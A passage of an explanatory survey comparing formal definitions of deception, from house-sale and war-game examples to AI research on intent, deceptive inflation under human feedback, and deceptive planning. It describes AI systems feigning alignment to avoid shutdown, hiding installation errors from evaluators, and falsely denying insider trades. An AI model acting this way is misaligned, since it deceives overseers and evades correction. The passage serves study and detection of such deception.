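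Their definition suits puffery very well, and it also explains why the honest newcomer misleads buyers. But it gives the speaker a lot of freedom to set the norm. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a judge who knows that 70% of defendants are innocent but still convicts 60% of all defendants, because a prosecutor has designed an investigation that points to guilt for all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. She knows how he designed it, so the evidence is only as misleading as she expects, and the definition would not count it as deceptive even though it gets innocent people convicted.

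### The Federal Trade Commission's test

Regulators face the same choice of comparison point when they decide whether an advertisement is deceptive. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1983) set out its approach in a letter to Congress and later restated it as a three-part test (FTC, 2016). A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers, those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances, and it is material, meaning it would probably affect what they do or decide.

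Sobel thinks the FTC's requirement that a seller's conduct be misleading fits his definition of deception, since the FTC counts omissions and an omission misleads only if the seller could have said something more useful. The reasonable consumer corresponds to the model of the listener, who could be credulous or fully rational, and the choice can change the verdict. For example, puffery misleads a credulous consumer but not a rational one. The materiality requirement goes beyond Sobel's definition of deception, and he matches the whole test with his definition of damage.

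A case in Sobel's 2023 talk shows how much depends on the alternative message. Kellogg advertised that children who ate Frosted Mini-Wheats were 20% more attentive than children who ate no breakfast, and it had a study to cite. The FTC argued that the claim was misleading though not literally false, because half the children showed no improvement. A parent who had never thought about cereal and attention may still have learned something true from the advertisement. Sobel compares the advertisement with a complete description of the evidence, or with an advertisement about something else.

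The FTC has recently proposed applying its test to AI systems. The National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, developers could be deceiving users if they secretly steer a system towards aims other than accuracy, and that half-truths can count as deception. To avoid this, a developer would have to make clear that the system does not aim to give the best answer possible. The comparison is therefore with the answer users expect the system to try to give, and a developer could not defend itself by showing that users knew even less before they asked. Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) explains that errors caused by the limits of the technology would not by themselves break the rule.

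Sobel's match between the FTC's test and damage is not exact, because a claim can affect a decision without making it worse. One example is the lie that gets a buyer who dreads damp to view a house that suits her. It misleads her and changes what she does, so it seems to pass all three parts of the test, but it is not damaging. The FTC also considers how a claim is likely to affect reasonable consumers in general. If the buyer who lives abroad believes the same claim but stays at home, it does her no harm, yet it could still be material because it would lead other buyers to view the house.

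## Whether the speaker must intend the false belief

Changing the comparison point does little to stop a definition from counting honest speakers as deceptive, such as Bob, the truthful murder suspect, or the seller who repeats a surveyor's mistake. Most people would want to know what these speakers were trying to do before judging them, and several formal definitions are meant to capture this intent without requiring direct access to the speaker's mind.

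### Accidents, blame and harm

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, give two examples that favour requiring intent. In one, a submarine honestly signals the location of a minefield to another submarine, but noise corrupts the message and the other crew gets the location wrong. In the other, a tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99% of the time calls a ball in when it was out. Both leave someone with a false belief, but neither seems to have deceived anyone. Regret doesn't distinguish these cases from deception. If the player had no idea where the ball landed and gives the umpire's call a probability of 0.99, her belief regret is +0.49, the same as for the buyer whose seller lied about the damp house.

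*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) lists blame, along with manipulation and responsibility, among the concepts that depend on intent. Intent also affects the remedy. A better radio would help prevent accidents like the submarine's, but it wouldn't give a lying seller a reason to stop.

The main argument against requiring intent is that it makes no difference to the harm. Shkolnikov (2026) remarks in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that even old poker-playing computers harmed gamblers, and that people could see this without a theory of what the machines intended.

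It is also unclear what it would mean for a program to intend anything. *The Secret Agenda* (2025), a study of lying by language models, sets aside definitions that assume the model has beliefs, because they may treat it too much like a person, and relies on observable behaviour instead. But the study's criteria include "knowingly false information", which an observer cannot identify without deciding what the model knows.

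### Benefit in place of intent

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, avoided the question of intent by asking who benefits. They adapted a definition that Searcy and Nowicki had written for animal communication. On the adapted version, a speaker deceives a listener if:

- the listener registers something from the speaker, which may include his withholding a signal;
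- she responds in a way that benefits him and would be appropriate if the signal meant that X was true;
- X is false.

A seller who earns a commission by telling a buyer that a damp house is sound meets all of these conditions. For an AI system, the benefit could be a higher reward in training, which engineers can measure directly. Searcy and Nowicki excluded withheld signals, partly because nobody expects animals to cooperate when they are fighting or choosing mates. Kenton and colleagues included them because people do want AI systems to cooperate.

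Kenton and colleagues' definition does not depend on whether the listener gains or loses, so it counts white lies as deceptive. They accept this because they would rather know whether an AI's statements are true, even when a false one would help. They also considered a simpler rule that would count any unreliable signal as deceptive. A signal can be defined as reliable if the listener does better on average by heeding it than by ignoring it, which is close to the regret test. They rejected the rule as too broad because it would count a harmless but useless remark as deceptive. The regret definition avoids this problem by treating zero regret as neutral.

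The benefit condition is meant to separate deception from error. If an AI says something false and gains nothing, it has made a mistake. Kenton and colleagues doubt that engineers can eliminate every error, since some arise by chance, but they hope engineers can prevent deception by changing what benefits the system.

But a speaker can also benefit from an accident. Suppose the seller honestly tells the buyer over the phone that the house is damp, but the line crackles and she hears "sound". She comes to view it and he earns his commission. Every condition holds, although he told her the truth. Shkolnikov gives an example with no agent, in which a system tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit this to the user. In a quarter of runs it trades and does not admit it. If the user then leaves it alone and it keeps the profit, it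 has benefited from his mistake, but it did not conceal the trade because of how that would affect him.

A year after Kenton and colleagues' paper, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) formalized the same idea, still without mentioning beliefs or intentions. In the main example, an AI system is equally likely to share its overseer's aims or not. It gains 10 if she leaves it running and loses 10 if she shuts it down. It also gains 1 if it behaves as it prefers and loses 1 if it doesn't. An AI that does not share her aims would rather not help people, but she will shut it down if it refuses, so it totals −9 by refusing and +9 by helping. Both kinds of AI therefore help, and she can't tell them apart.

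Under the 2022 definition, the AI has an incentive to deceive the overseer because, if she could see which kind of AI she had, it would no longer have any incentive to influence her decision, and she would sometimes decide differently. The paper also applies the definition to an AI that deceives a human as a side effect of pursuing accurate predictions. The same researchers' 2023 definition requires intention, so it seems to exclude a pure side effect.

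### Belief and intention as behaviour

The 2023 definition uses a structural causal game, a diagram of a situation in which several agents make decisions, with probabilities connecting its parts. Chance variables describe the world, decision variables describe what the agents do, and utility variables describe what they gain. A solid arrow means that one variable affects another, and a dotted arrow shows what an agent can see when it decides. In the house sale, the condition of the walls is a chance variable. A dotted arrow runs from it to the seller's message, and another runs from the message to the buyer's choice. The buyer's utility depends on the condition of the walls and her choice.

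A POMDP and a causal game can describe the same sale. The game's advantage is that an analyst can change one part of it, such as whether the buyer can see the walls, and work out what each agent would then do. Ward and colleagues use such changes to define both belief and intention.

Under their definition, an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it knows the statement is true and would have acted differently had it known the statement was false. They equate this with what philosophers call acceptance, and "accept" is the better word here because a belief in a POMDP is a probability distribution. The original buyer assigns a probability of 0.79 to "sound" and goes to view the house. She would also go if she knew it was sound, but would stay at home if she knew it was damp, so she accepts that it is sound. The neighbour who enjoys looking round any house would go in either case,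 so she accepts neither that it is sound nor that it is damp.

Ward and colleagues define intention by asking why the agent chose its action. In the fuller 2024 account, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would not bother, so she intends them to grow. The seller says "sound" to earn 1 for a viewing. If the buyer were certain to come anyway, "damp" would earn him the same, so he intends her to come.

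The test separates what an agent wants from the side effects of getting it. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car. But the test counts the steps towards a goal as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to stop people from switching it off, because it would skip either step if that step's result were guaranteed.

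Ward and colleagues refined the test in 2024 to handle more complicated motives. Suppose Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and save tax, and none of these reasons would be enough on its own. If just one of these benefits were guaranteed whether or not she gave, she would still give, so under the simple test she intends none of them. Under the refined test, she intends the smallest set of outcomes that together explain her choice. That set includes all three benefits but not the charity's newsletter, which she receives as a side effect.

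With these pieces in place, a speaker deceives a listener about a statement if:

- the speaker intends to bring about the listener's decision;
- the listener accepts the statement, and it is false;
- the speaker does not accept the statement.

The submarine's crew did not mean to send the other crew into the mines, so it fails the first test. The umpire fails the last test because he accepted that the ball was in.

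### The attacker and the defender

The main example in the 2023 paper is a war game. The defender, who is the speaker here, is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. He knows which he is, and chooses whether to defend or retreat. The attacker sees his choice and decides whether to attack. She gains 1 if she attacks a weak defender or leaves a strong one alone, and nothing otherwise. The defender gains 2 if she does not attack, and 1 if he defends when strong or retreats when weak.

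In one equilibrium, the defender always defends and the attacker attacks only if he retreats.

| | He defends, and she does not attack | He retreats, and she attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong defender's gain | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 |
| Weak defender's gain | 2 | 1 |

All else equal, a weak defender would rather retreat, but he gains more overall by defending. The attacker knows that weak and strong defenders both defend, so she learns nothing from seeing him defend. She still thinks he is strong with probability 0.9, and expects a payoff of 0.9 from leaving him alone and 0.1 from attacking.

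Suppose this defender is weak. The attacker leaves him alone, as she would if she knew he was strong, but she would attack if she knew he was weak. She therefore falsely accepts that he is strong. Always defending earns him 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 on average, while the honest policy of retreating when weak would earn 2.8. If it were certain that she would never attack, the honest policy would earn 3, so he would choose it. He therefore defends to prevent an attack, which means he intends her decision. He does not accept that he is strong, because he would defend whichever type he was. All the conditions hold, so he has deceived her.

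Measured by regret, the speaker is instead neutral. The attacker would have left the speaker alone on her prior belief, and seeing him defend changes neither her belief nor her action, so her task regret and belief regret are both zero. Sobel's comparison point would make him deceptive, since retreating would have revealed his weakness.

The attacker may not have a false belief. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the defender is weak, which matches how often that happens. She accepts that he is strong only in the sense that she acts as if he is. He did not cause her to accept this, since she would have done so before he moved. He stopped her from finding out that he was weak, which is closer to sustaining a false belief than to creating one.

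### What the definition changes

Whatever one thinks of the war game, requiring intention resolves several cases that regret could not. One is the case of the two sellers who drive away a distrustful buyer by telling her that a sound house is sound, one out of honesty and the other to keep it for his brother. The honest seller did not speak in order to keep her away, so he has not deceived her. The other seller has deceived her. He spoke in order to keep her away, since he would be just as happy to say "damp" if she were certain to stay at home. He also does not accept that the house is damp, since he would not bother to keep a damp one for his brother.

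Under this definition, unlike Sobel's, the honest seller also does not count as deceiving if he knows that the buyer distrusts him, as long as he says "sound" because he refuses to lie. Bob's truthful answer to the police is not deceptive either, because his reasons for giving it do not include being convicted.

The seller who repeats a surveyor's mistake is a more complicated case, because it depends on what he would have said had he known about the damp. If he would have said "damp", he accepts that the house is sound and has made an honest mistake. If he would have said "sound" anyway, his message does not depend on the condition of the house. By the behavioural test he then does not accept that it is sound, even if he is privately convinced that it is, so he counts as a deceiver. Some people will think he deserves that label, but under the usual meaning of "believe" he would be classed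 with the umpire.

What the listener accepts under this test can also differ from what she thinks. A buyer who gives "sound" a probability of 0.4 goes to view the house, because her threshold is 1/3. By the test, she accepts that it is sound, though she thinks it is probably damp. The seller's lie convinces the buyer who lives abroad that the house is probably sound, but she will not risk the journey, so by the test she accepts that it is damp. Since the house is in fact damp, the seller does not count as deceiving her under this definition, just as he does not under task regret.

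Ward and colleagues admit that an all-or-nothing notion of belief may measure deception less precisely than a continuous one, and that behaviour may not reveal what an agent believes or intends. *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, the longer 2023 paper from the same group, has the same three conditions. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) write in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that the longer paper proves some results any sensible account should satisfy, such as that an agent cannot accept a statement and its opposite at once, and cannot intentionally cause an outcome it has no power to influence.

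### Checking for deception during training

Because the definition refers only to behaviour, a program can check it. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, wrote an algorithm that tests the definition's conditions for every way a game's chance variables could turn out. They used it in two small games to compare ways of training a speaker not to deceive.

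One method removes the speaker's influence on the listener during training, so he has nothing to gain by misleading her. The other, called shielding, starts with a policy known to be safe and replaces it with a better one only if the algorithm finds no deception.

In the war game, an ordinary learner settled on always defending, which is deceptive. Both methods produced the best honest policy instead. In the other game, the speaker sees a number from 0 to 2, and the listener has to bet on it after hearing his report. He usually gains when she bets correctly, but one time in ten he gains more if she bets on the next number up (or on 0 if the number is 2). An ordinary learner reported honestly nine times out of ten and lied on the tenth. Shielding produced the honest policy. Removing the speaker's influence produced nothing useful, because he could earn a reward only by influencing the listener,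 and informing her is a way of influencing her.

On the tenth occasion, the speaker also counts as deceptive by the regret measure. If a correct bet is worth 1, the listener would have won 1/3 on average by guessing and now wins nothing. Averaged over all the games, though, she wins 0.9 by listening to him, so her task regret is about −0.57 and he counts as altruistic. The algorithm labels the whole policy deceptive if it finds deception in any one setting. But an engineer who penalised average regret would have no reason to object to a speaker who is usually useful and lies when it benefits him.

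Sahbane and colleagues describe their games as simplistic, since anyone could find the best policies without training. Each game has only one step, and the listener's policy is fixed. Going through every setting would be impossible in a large problem, and shielding needs an existing safe policy.

### Deceptive inflation

Many AI companies train their systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare examples of a system's behaviour and choose the ones they prefer, a program estimates a reward from these choices, and the system learns to maximise that reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the people see only part of what the system does. The evaluator is then a listener with incomplete observations, and the system can be rewarded for making its work look better than it is.

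Their example is an agent that installs software and can redirect error messages so the user never sees them. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 to the user, a visible failure −2, and a hidden failure −4 because it is harder to fix. Skipping the job is worth 0. The installation works half the time, and when it works, the log shows a success. If the log is empty, the user thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 75% chance that it skipped the job, so he values an empty log at −1.

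| What the agent does | True return | Apparent return | Average overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the job | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Installs and shows any errors | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Installs and hides any errors | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The return is the total reward, and the apparent return is the user's estimate of it from what he can see. When the agent hides a failure, the user values the result at −1 although it is worth −4, so he overestimates it by 3. This happens half the time, so he overestimates the return by 1.5 on average. Training on his feedback would teach the agent to hide errors, because hiding them has the highest apparent return, 2.5. If the user thought that more than half of empty logs meant a hidden failure, showing errors would look better to him, and the agent would learn to show them.

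Lang and colleagues say that a policy exhibits deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if both its average overestimation and its apparent return are higher. For example, hiding errors instead of showing them raises the average overestimation from 0 to 1.5 and the apparent return from 2 to 2.5.

Lang and colleagues' definition requires a rise in apparent return where other definitions require intention, so it can be applied without establishing whether the agent wanted the user to be wrong. They start from a definition by Park and colleagues, who describe deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Overestimation represents the false beliefs, and apparent return represents the outcome the system pursues. This is reasonable for an agent trained on human feedback, because its training rewards apparent return.

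However, the definition does not require the overestimation to cause the gain. Compared with skipping the job, hiding errors raises the apparent return from −1 to 2.5, but it also raises the true return from 0 to 1, so a user who saw everything would prefer it too. Part of the gain comes from doing useful work. Lang and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by using the policy with the highest true return as the reference. No policy can have a higher true return than that one, so any gain in apparent return must come from a change in the evaluator's errors.

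That is also the key to their theorem. An evaluator can underestimate as well as overestimate, and for any policy

apparent return − true return = average overestimation − average underestimation

A policy that is best by apparent return but not by true return has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than one that is best by true return but not by apparent return. The left side of the equation is therefore larger for the first policy, and so is the right side, which means that the first policy has more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. If it has more overestimation, it exhibits deceptive inflation. If it has less underestimation, it exhibits what Lang and colleagues call overjustification, in which the agent gives up some true return to make a better impression. They compare this to a student who spends an entire weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail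 and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. The theorem assumes that the state fully determines what the evaluator sees, which ensures that training on the evaluator's choices, given unlimited data, would maximise apparent return.

The proof depends on the evaluator not knowing the agent's policy. If he knew it exactly and reasoned perfectly, his estimates would be right on average, and the apparent return would equal the true one. Lang and colleagues regard that as unrealistic. In simulations, they tried the more modest remedy of giving the learning program information about what the evaluator could see and how he interpreted it. This found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed, though they attribute one of the three to luck.

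### An accident and a failed lie

The accident on the telephone and a lie that fails show how these definitions differ. In the accident, the seller honestly says that the house is damp, but the buyer hears "sound". Her beliefs and choice are the same as if he had lied, so her task regret is +5 and her belief regret is +0.49. Ward and colleagues would not call this deception, because he was not trying to get her to come.

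Deceptive inflation concerns an evaluator who judges an agent's work, so to apply it here, suppose the buyer judges honest sellers by what she expects to gain from listening to them, and 30% of houses are sound. Some sellers write to her, and others ring on a line that swaps "sound" and "damp" in one call in ten. She trusts either kind of message at 0.9. When a seller writes, she hears "sound" about 30% of houses, expects 6.9 from each and never overestimates, so the apparent return is about 2.1. When he rings, she hears "sound" about 34% of houses, and the apparent return is about 2.35. She also overestimates the damp houses that she thinks are sound, by 11.9 each, or 0.83 on average over all houses. Because the apparent return and her average overestimation are both higher, an honest seller who rings exhibits deceptive inflation relative to one who writes. The rise in apparent return does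 not substitute for intent here, because accidental changes from "damp" to "sound" also raise it.

In the failed lie, suppose the seller tells the pessimistic buyer that a damp house is sound, hoping she will come. Her probability for "sound" rises only from 0.05 to 0.32, so she stays at home. Her task regret is zero and her belief regret is +0.27. Her behaviour shows that she still accepts that the house is damp, so the seller has not deceived her by Ward and colleagues' definition. There is no overestimation either, because she expects nothing from staying at home and gets nothing. If a survey had already made her certain about the damp, even her belief regret would be zero.

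| Case | Task regret | Belief regret | Intentional deception? | Deceptive inflation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie that brings the buyer to a damp house | +5 | +0.49 | Yes | Yes |
| Honest warning that she mishears | +5 | +0.49 | No | Yes, relative to writing |
| Lie to the pessimist | 0 | +0.27 | No | No |
| Lie to a buyer who has read a survey | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Weak defender who stands his ground | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |

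The war game does not count as deceptive inflation because the attacker expects to gain 0.9 when the defender always defends, and 1 when he is honest. Always defending therefore makes her less optimistic on average, even though she overestimates her gain when he is weak. Deceptive inflation covers only speakers who benefit from looking good, so it also excludes a seller who tells a trusting buyer that his sound house is damp because he wants to keep it for his brother.

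None of these definitions counts a lie that changes nothing as deception, however hard the speaker tried. Requiring intent as well makes a definition narrower, since the speaker must both try and succeed. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), a study of deception by language models, instead adapts a definition from psychology in which deception is a deliberate attempt to create a false belief, "whether successful or not". This suits a researcher who wants to know whether a model is inclined to deceive, but it drops the requirement that the attempt succeed, which is the only part of the definition an observer can check without knowing what the speaker was trying to do.

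### Looking for intent in language models

Ward and colleagues' conditions are easy to test in a game with two choices but harder to test in a language model, which can say almost anything. In the 2024 paper, they show that an observer can recover an agent's intentions from its behaviour if the agent is robustly optimal. This roughly means that the agent would adapt as well as possible to any change in its circumstances, which language models often fail to do.

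The test for what a model accepts is also hard to run. To find out whether a model would act differently if it knew a statement was false, an experimenter has to give it that knowledge. Smith and colleagues share the view that a system has a belief to the extent that the belief helps predict what the system does. But they warn that telling a model something new may change its belief, lead it to play a role, or give it a reason to mislead, and that it is difficult to tell which has happened.

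Shkolnikov proposes a narrower test, in which a model plays a trader who may have traded on insider information and must report what it did. Falsely denying such a trade would protect its profit, while falsely confessing to one would gain it nothing. A model that makes mistakes might favour either falsehood, but one that favours the false denial much more seems to respond to the advantage of misleading someone. He recommends comparing the scores the model gives to the possible answers, not just reading the answer it prints, because models usually choose their words partly at random and may print a lie that they scored as unlikely.

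He ran experiments of this kind on two families of models. Some behaviour that looked deceptive did not come from the mechanism it suggested, but other results gave direct evidence that what the listener knows can affect whether a model prefers to mislead. He adds that even this evidence does not show that the strategy began with the model. The model may have learned it from training data or taken it from the instructions for its role, like a person reading out a misleading script. Ward and colleagues' test doesn't depend on where an agent's aims come from, so a model that adopts the aim of its role could still count as intending to deceive.

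Starace and colleagues instead apply the three conditions to algorithms by looking for intent in the design. They say an algorithm intentionally causes an outcome if producing that outcome is the reason for its structure. One example is a computer-game character that works out what a player wants and then gives advice suited to a different goal. In the experiment, the players were also language models. About 96% of the successful deception used true statements and selective framing, so a check for false statements would have missed nearly all of it. The character's design, however, leaves little doubt about its purpose.

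Looking for intent in a model's design works less well when nobody designed the model to deceive. Starace and colleagues stress that language models have misled people in tests although no researcher had given them that objective. Those models did not intend to deceive if intent has to be in the design, but they may have if it only has to be in their behaviour, and an observer would need something like Shkolnikov's experiment to find it there.

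Starace and colleagues ignore intent when deciding how dangerous a piece of deception research is. They propose four risk levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and assign them according to what a deceptive system could do. A laboratory takes the same precautions with a pathogen whether it wants to make a vaccine or a weapon. They argue that researchers should treat a method of deceiving people the same way, because anyone who reads about it can use it for their own purposes.

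## Planning over another agent's beliefs, and listeners who expect deception

A speaker who wants to mislead a listener has to predict how her beliefs will change. A suspicious listener can try to work out what he is doing, but a naive listener never does, because her trust in him is fixed. Some researchers have studied how a deceiver plans by giving him a reward that depends on another agent's beliefs. Others have given the listener a model of the speaker's beliefs and motives, and studied how much that protects her.

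### A reward that depends on someone else's belief

In *Deception in Optimal Control*, Ornik and Topcu (2018) imagine robbers heading for a bank while the police watch. The police know the target is one of three banks, but not which one. The robbers get the money if they reach the target while the police suspect another bank, but walk into a trap if the police have guessed correctly.

If the state is just the robbers' position, an ordinary reward function of state and action can't describe their reward, because the same action in the same place can be rewarded or penalized depending on what the police believe. Ornik and Topcu therefore use a belief-induced reward, L(s, B, a), where B is the adversary's belief. B could be a probability distribution, but in their simulation it is a single guess, the bank that the police think is the target. The robbers get +10 for each step at the target while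 the guess is wrong, −10 while it is right, and 0 anywhere else.

The robbers then plan over pairs of a position and a guess, because each move can change both. If the next pair depends only on the present pair and the move, this is an ordinary Markov decision process, and standard methods will find the best policy. The communication POMDP of Abdulhai and colleagues likewise includes the listener's belief as part of the state.

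At each step of the simulation, the police keep their guess with probability 0.9. Otherwise they choose at random among the banks that the robbers have just moved closer to or are standing at, and if there are none they keep their guess. If the robbers go straight to the target and stay there, the police eventually guess it and never change their guess, so the robbers' average reward per step approaches −10. The best deceptive policy earns about 3.9. Under this policy, the robbers stay at the target until the police guess correctly, which takes about ten steps on average, then walk towards another bank until the police change their guess, and go back.

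The trick works every time because the police have no memory. Ornik and Topcu admit that such an adversary is easy to fool and that a smarter one would notice the pattern.

### Misleading by conduct

The robbers never say anything to the police. In a POMDP, an observation can be anything an agent perceives, so a few steps towards the wrong bank can change a belief just as the word "sound" can. A seller could put a piano against a damp wall and let the buyer conclude that nobody would keep a piano there unless the wall was dry.

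In another of Ornik and Topcu's examples, an agent gets more reward the closer it is to a target, but gets none if an observer believes it is within one square of its actual position. Moving under camouflage reduces its reward by 5 and hides the move nine times in ten. Once the observer has found the agent at the target, the best policy is to walk away in plain sight and then return under camouflage. The observer's belief about the agent's position is correct while the agent walks away, and becomes false only when the agent turns back unseen.

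Ornik and Topcu define deception as an agent planning better by using any knowledge of its adversary's beliefs and how they affect the agent's reward. This definition is too broad when the observer is not an adversary. A driver who signals a left turn also uses what he knows about other people's beliefs, because he is safer if they expect him to turn, but he is informing them. Ornik and Topcu exclude this case by assuming that the observer is an adversary who would use a correct belief against the agent. A belief-induced reward can explain why an agent would want to deceive, but a separate test is needed to determine whether it did.

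### When the deceiver cannot see the belief

So far the robbers have known what the police think at every step. If they don't, they have to keep a probability for each possible guess and update it using the police's rule. This makes the problem a mixed-observability process, a type of POMDP in which the agent sees part of the state (its own position) but not the rest (the guess). If the robbers knew the first guess and the rule involved no chance, they could work out every later guess and would lose nothing by not seeing them. With a random rule, they may leave the bank too early or stay too long.

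An approximate policy for robbers who could not see the guess earned less than the policy for fully informed robbers, but far more than going straight to the target. Other gaps in the robbers' knowledge reduced their earnings less. When they knew only that the police reconsidered with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2, or that the bank was worth between 1 and 20 a step, they still earned about 3.5. Ornik and Topcu did not let the robbers learn from their own rewards, although the robbers could have inferred from a loss of 10 at the bank that the police had guessed correctly. A seller in the 2024 model gets this kind of feedback because he sees whether the buyer books a viewing.

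### Hiding a goal and suggesting a false one

A deceiver can leave an observer unsure of the truth or convince her of something false. *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2022) gives each strategy its own formula. The agent might be a delivery drone programmed to hide its destination from attackers. The observer assigns a probability to each possible destination based on how efficient the drone's path so far would be as a route there.

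With two possible destinations, let p be the observer's probability for the true one. At each step the drone pays a cost, and it chooses the route with the lowest total cost that still gets it to its goal. The costs are

exaggeration: 1 + p − (1 − p) = 2p

ambiguity: 2 × |p − (1 − p)|

| The observer's probability for the true goal | Cost if the drone exaggerates | Cost if it stays ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
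| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

An exaggerating drone flies towards a decoy to make the observer confident about the wrong destination. For an ambiguous drone, a confident wrong guess is as bad as a confident right one. If the observer starts at even odds and the drone keeps her there, her belief regret is zero, so the 2024 definition would not count ambiguity as deceptive. Sobel's definition would, because a direct flight would have shown her where the drone was going. Mahon's objection to calling ignorance deception also applies, because the observer has no false belief about the drone's destination.

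In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025) give the observer the harder task of inferring a system's reward function from its behaviour, known as inverse reinforcement learning. They distinguish deception from privacy methods, which only make the observer less certain and may still let her guess well enough to do harm. Their "diversionary" deception leads her to any false conclusion about the system's goals, while "targeted" deception leads her to a particular one. "Equivocal" deception makes the true goal and a chosen false one seem equally likely, which is close to ambiguity, though Kim and colleagues count it as deception.

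They tested all three on a simulated computer network with one real machine and three decoys. Each machine can be normal, targeted, exploited or breached, and can wait, defend itself or reset. The attacker infers how much each machine gains in each state and picks the one that seems most important. When the system only maximised its reward, the attacker picked the real machine.

Kim and colleagues added a term to the system's objective. The term rewards behaviour that differs from the best policy for diversionary deception, and behaviour that resembles a chosen false pattern for targeted deception. For equivocal deception, it penalises any difference between the time spent on real goals and on decoy ones. With enough weight on this term, the attacker picked a decoy under diversionary deception, picked the intended decoy under targeted deception, and could barely tell the real machine from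 one decoy under equivocal deception. These results held for three methods of inference, and the system kept at least 97% of its best possible reward. Kim and colleagues also proved limits on the lost reward that rise in proportion to the weight, so an engineer can decide in advance how much reward to risk.

Unlike the 2024 regret definition, this approach defines deception by the observer's beliefs and does not need to specify a reward for her. It suits a defender who knows what an attacker is trying to find out but not what she would gain from it.

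The observer's expectations limit what any of these strategies can achieve. Savas and colleagues point out that an observer who expects the agent to wander inefficiently learns nothing from its path. If she starts with even odds, they stay even whatever route the agent takes. Since no route can mislead her, the best "deceptive" policy is to take the shortest way to the goal.

### How trust changes the posterior

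A buyer who thinks that a seller's words have nothing to do with the truth is protected in the same way. Her prior for "sound" is still 0.3. If she thinks he tells the truth with probability t, then after hearing "sound" her belief is

b′(sound) = 0.3t ÷ (0.3t + 0.7(1 − t))

A trust of 0.9 gives the familiar 0.79. For 0.5 the result is 0.15 ÷ 0.50, and for 0.1 it is 0.03 ÷ 0.66.

| Her trust in the seller | Her belief in "sound" after he says "sound" | After he says "damp" | When she views the house |
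|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.05 | If he says "sound" |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Never |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.79 | If he says "damp" |

Strong distrust protects a buyer less than indifference does. If the seller of a damp house knows which kind of buyer he is talking to, he can get a trusting buyer to view the house by saying it is sound, and a distrustful one by admitting it is damp. Neither statement persuades a buyer whose trust is 0.5, but she also gains nothing from an honest seller.

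A single figure for trust doesn't show why a statement might be false. The buyer could arrive at 0.9 because she thinks the seller always knows the state of the walls and lies about one house in ten, or because she thinks he never lies but relies on a surveyor who is wrong one time in ten. To treat these sellers differently, for example when one of them has something to gain, she needs a model of what the seller believes and wants.

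### Beliefs about beliefs

An interactive POMDP adds a model of the other agent to the planning agent's state. The model covers the other agent's beliefs, possible actions, observations, and preferences. Since those beliefs may include beliefs about the planning agent, the models nest. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the world, a level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents, and so on. To predict what the other agent will do, the planning agent solves the other agent's decision problem from that agent's point of view.

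Gmytrasiewicz added messages to this framework and called the result a communicative interactive POMDP. In simplified form, the listener's update after a message m is

p(state, speaker's belief | m) ∝ p(m | speaker's belief) × p(speaker's belief | state) × p(state)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The last factor is her prior. The middle one describes how well informed the speaker is, and the first describes his sincerity, or how closely what he says follows what he believes. Suppose Joe tells a friend in Palo Alto that it is 45°F outside, when she expected about 60. His weather app may be set to Chicago, in which case he is sincere but badly informed. He may also be a prankster. If he is putting on shorts as he says it, his conduct is evidence against his words.

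The listener doesn't assume that the speaker is sincere. She expects him to send whichever messages serve his interests, given what he believes and wants, and she may be unsure what he wants. Suppose the buyer thinks that 80% of sellers are honest and the other 20% call every house sound. If a seller says "sound", her belief that his house is sound becomes

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.68

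Hearing "sound" also raises her probability that the seller is the kind who always says "sound", from 0.20 to 0.20 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.45. If he had said "damp", she would have been certain that he was honest.

Modelling the speaker also stops a listener from counting the same evidence twice. Gmytrasiewicz's main example is a version of the tiger problem with two friendly agents. They hear growls from the correct side only 60% of the time, and they tell each other their probability that the tiger is on the left. Alone, an agent would need seven growls from the left to reach a probability of 0.94. With a partner, she needs only four of her own, because she learns about three of his from his messages. When he reports 0.77, she recognises that this already includes a growl she had told him about. The naive listener of 2025, by contrast, treats every message as new evidence.

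If her partner might not be a friend, his report of "left" could mean that he heard the tiger on the right and wants her to open the right-hand door. Gmytrasiewicz mentions this possibility but leaves deception to later work. He does suggest two protections for a listener: reasoning more deeply than the speaker and planning further ahead. A prankster who lies about the weather gets a laugh, but if his friend can refuse to believe him in future, he may decide that the lie isn't worth it.

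### A listener who reasons one level too few

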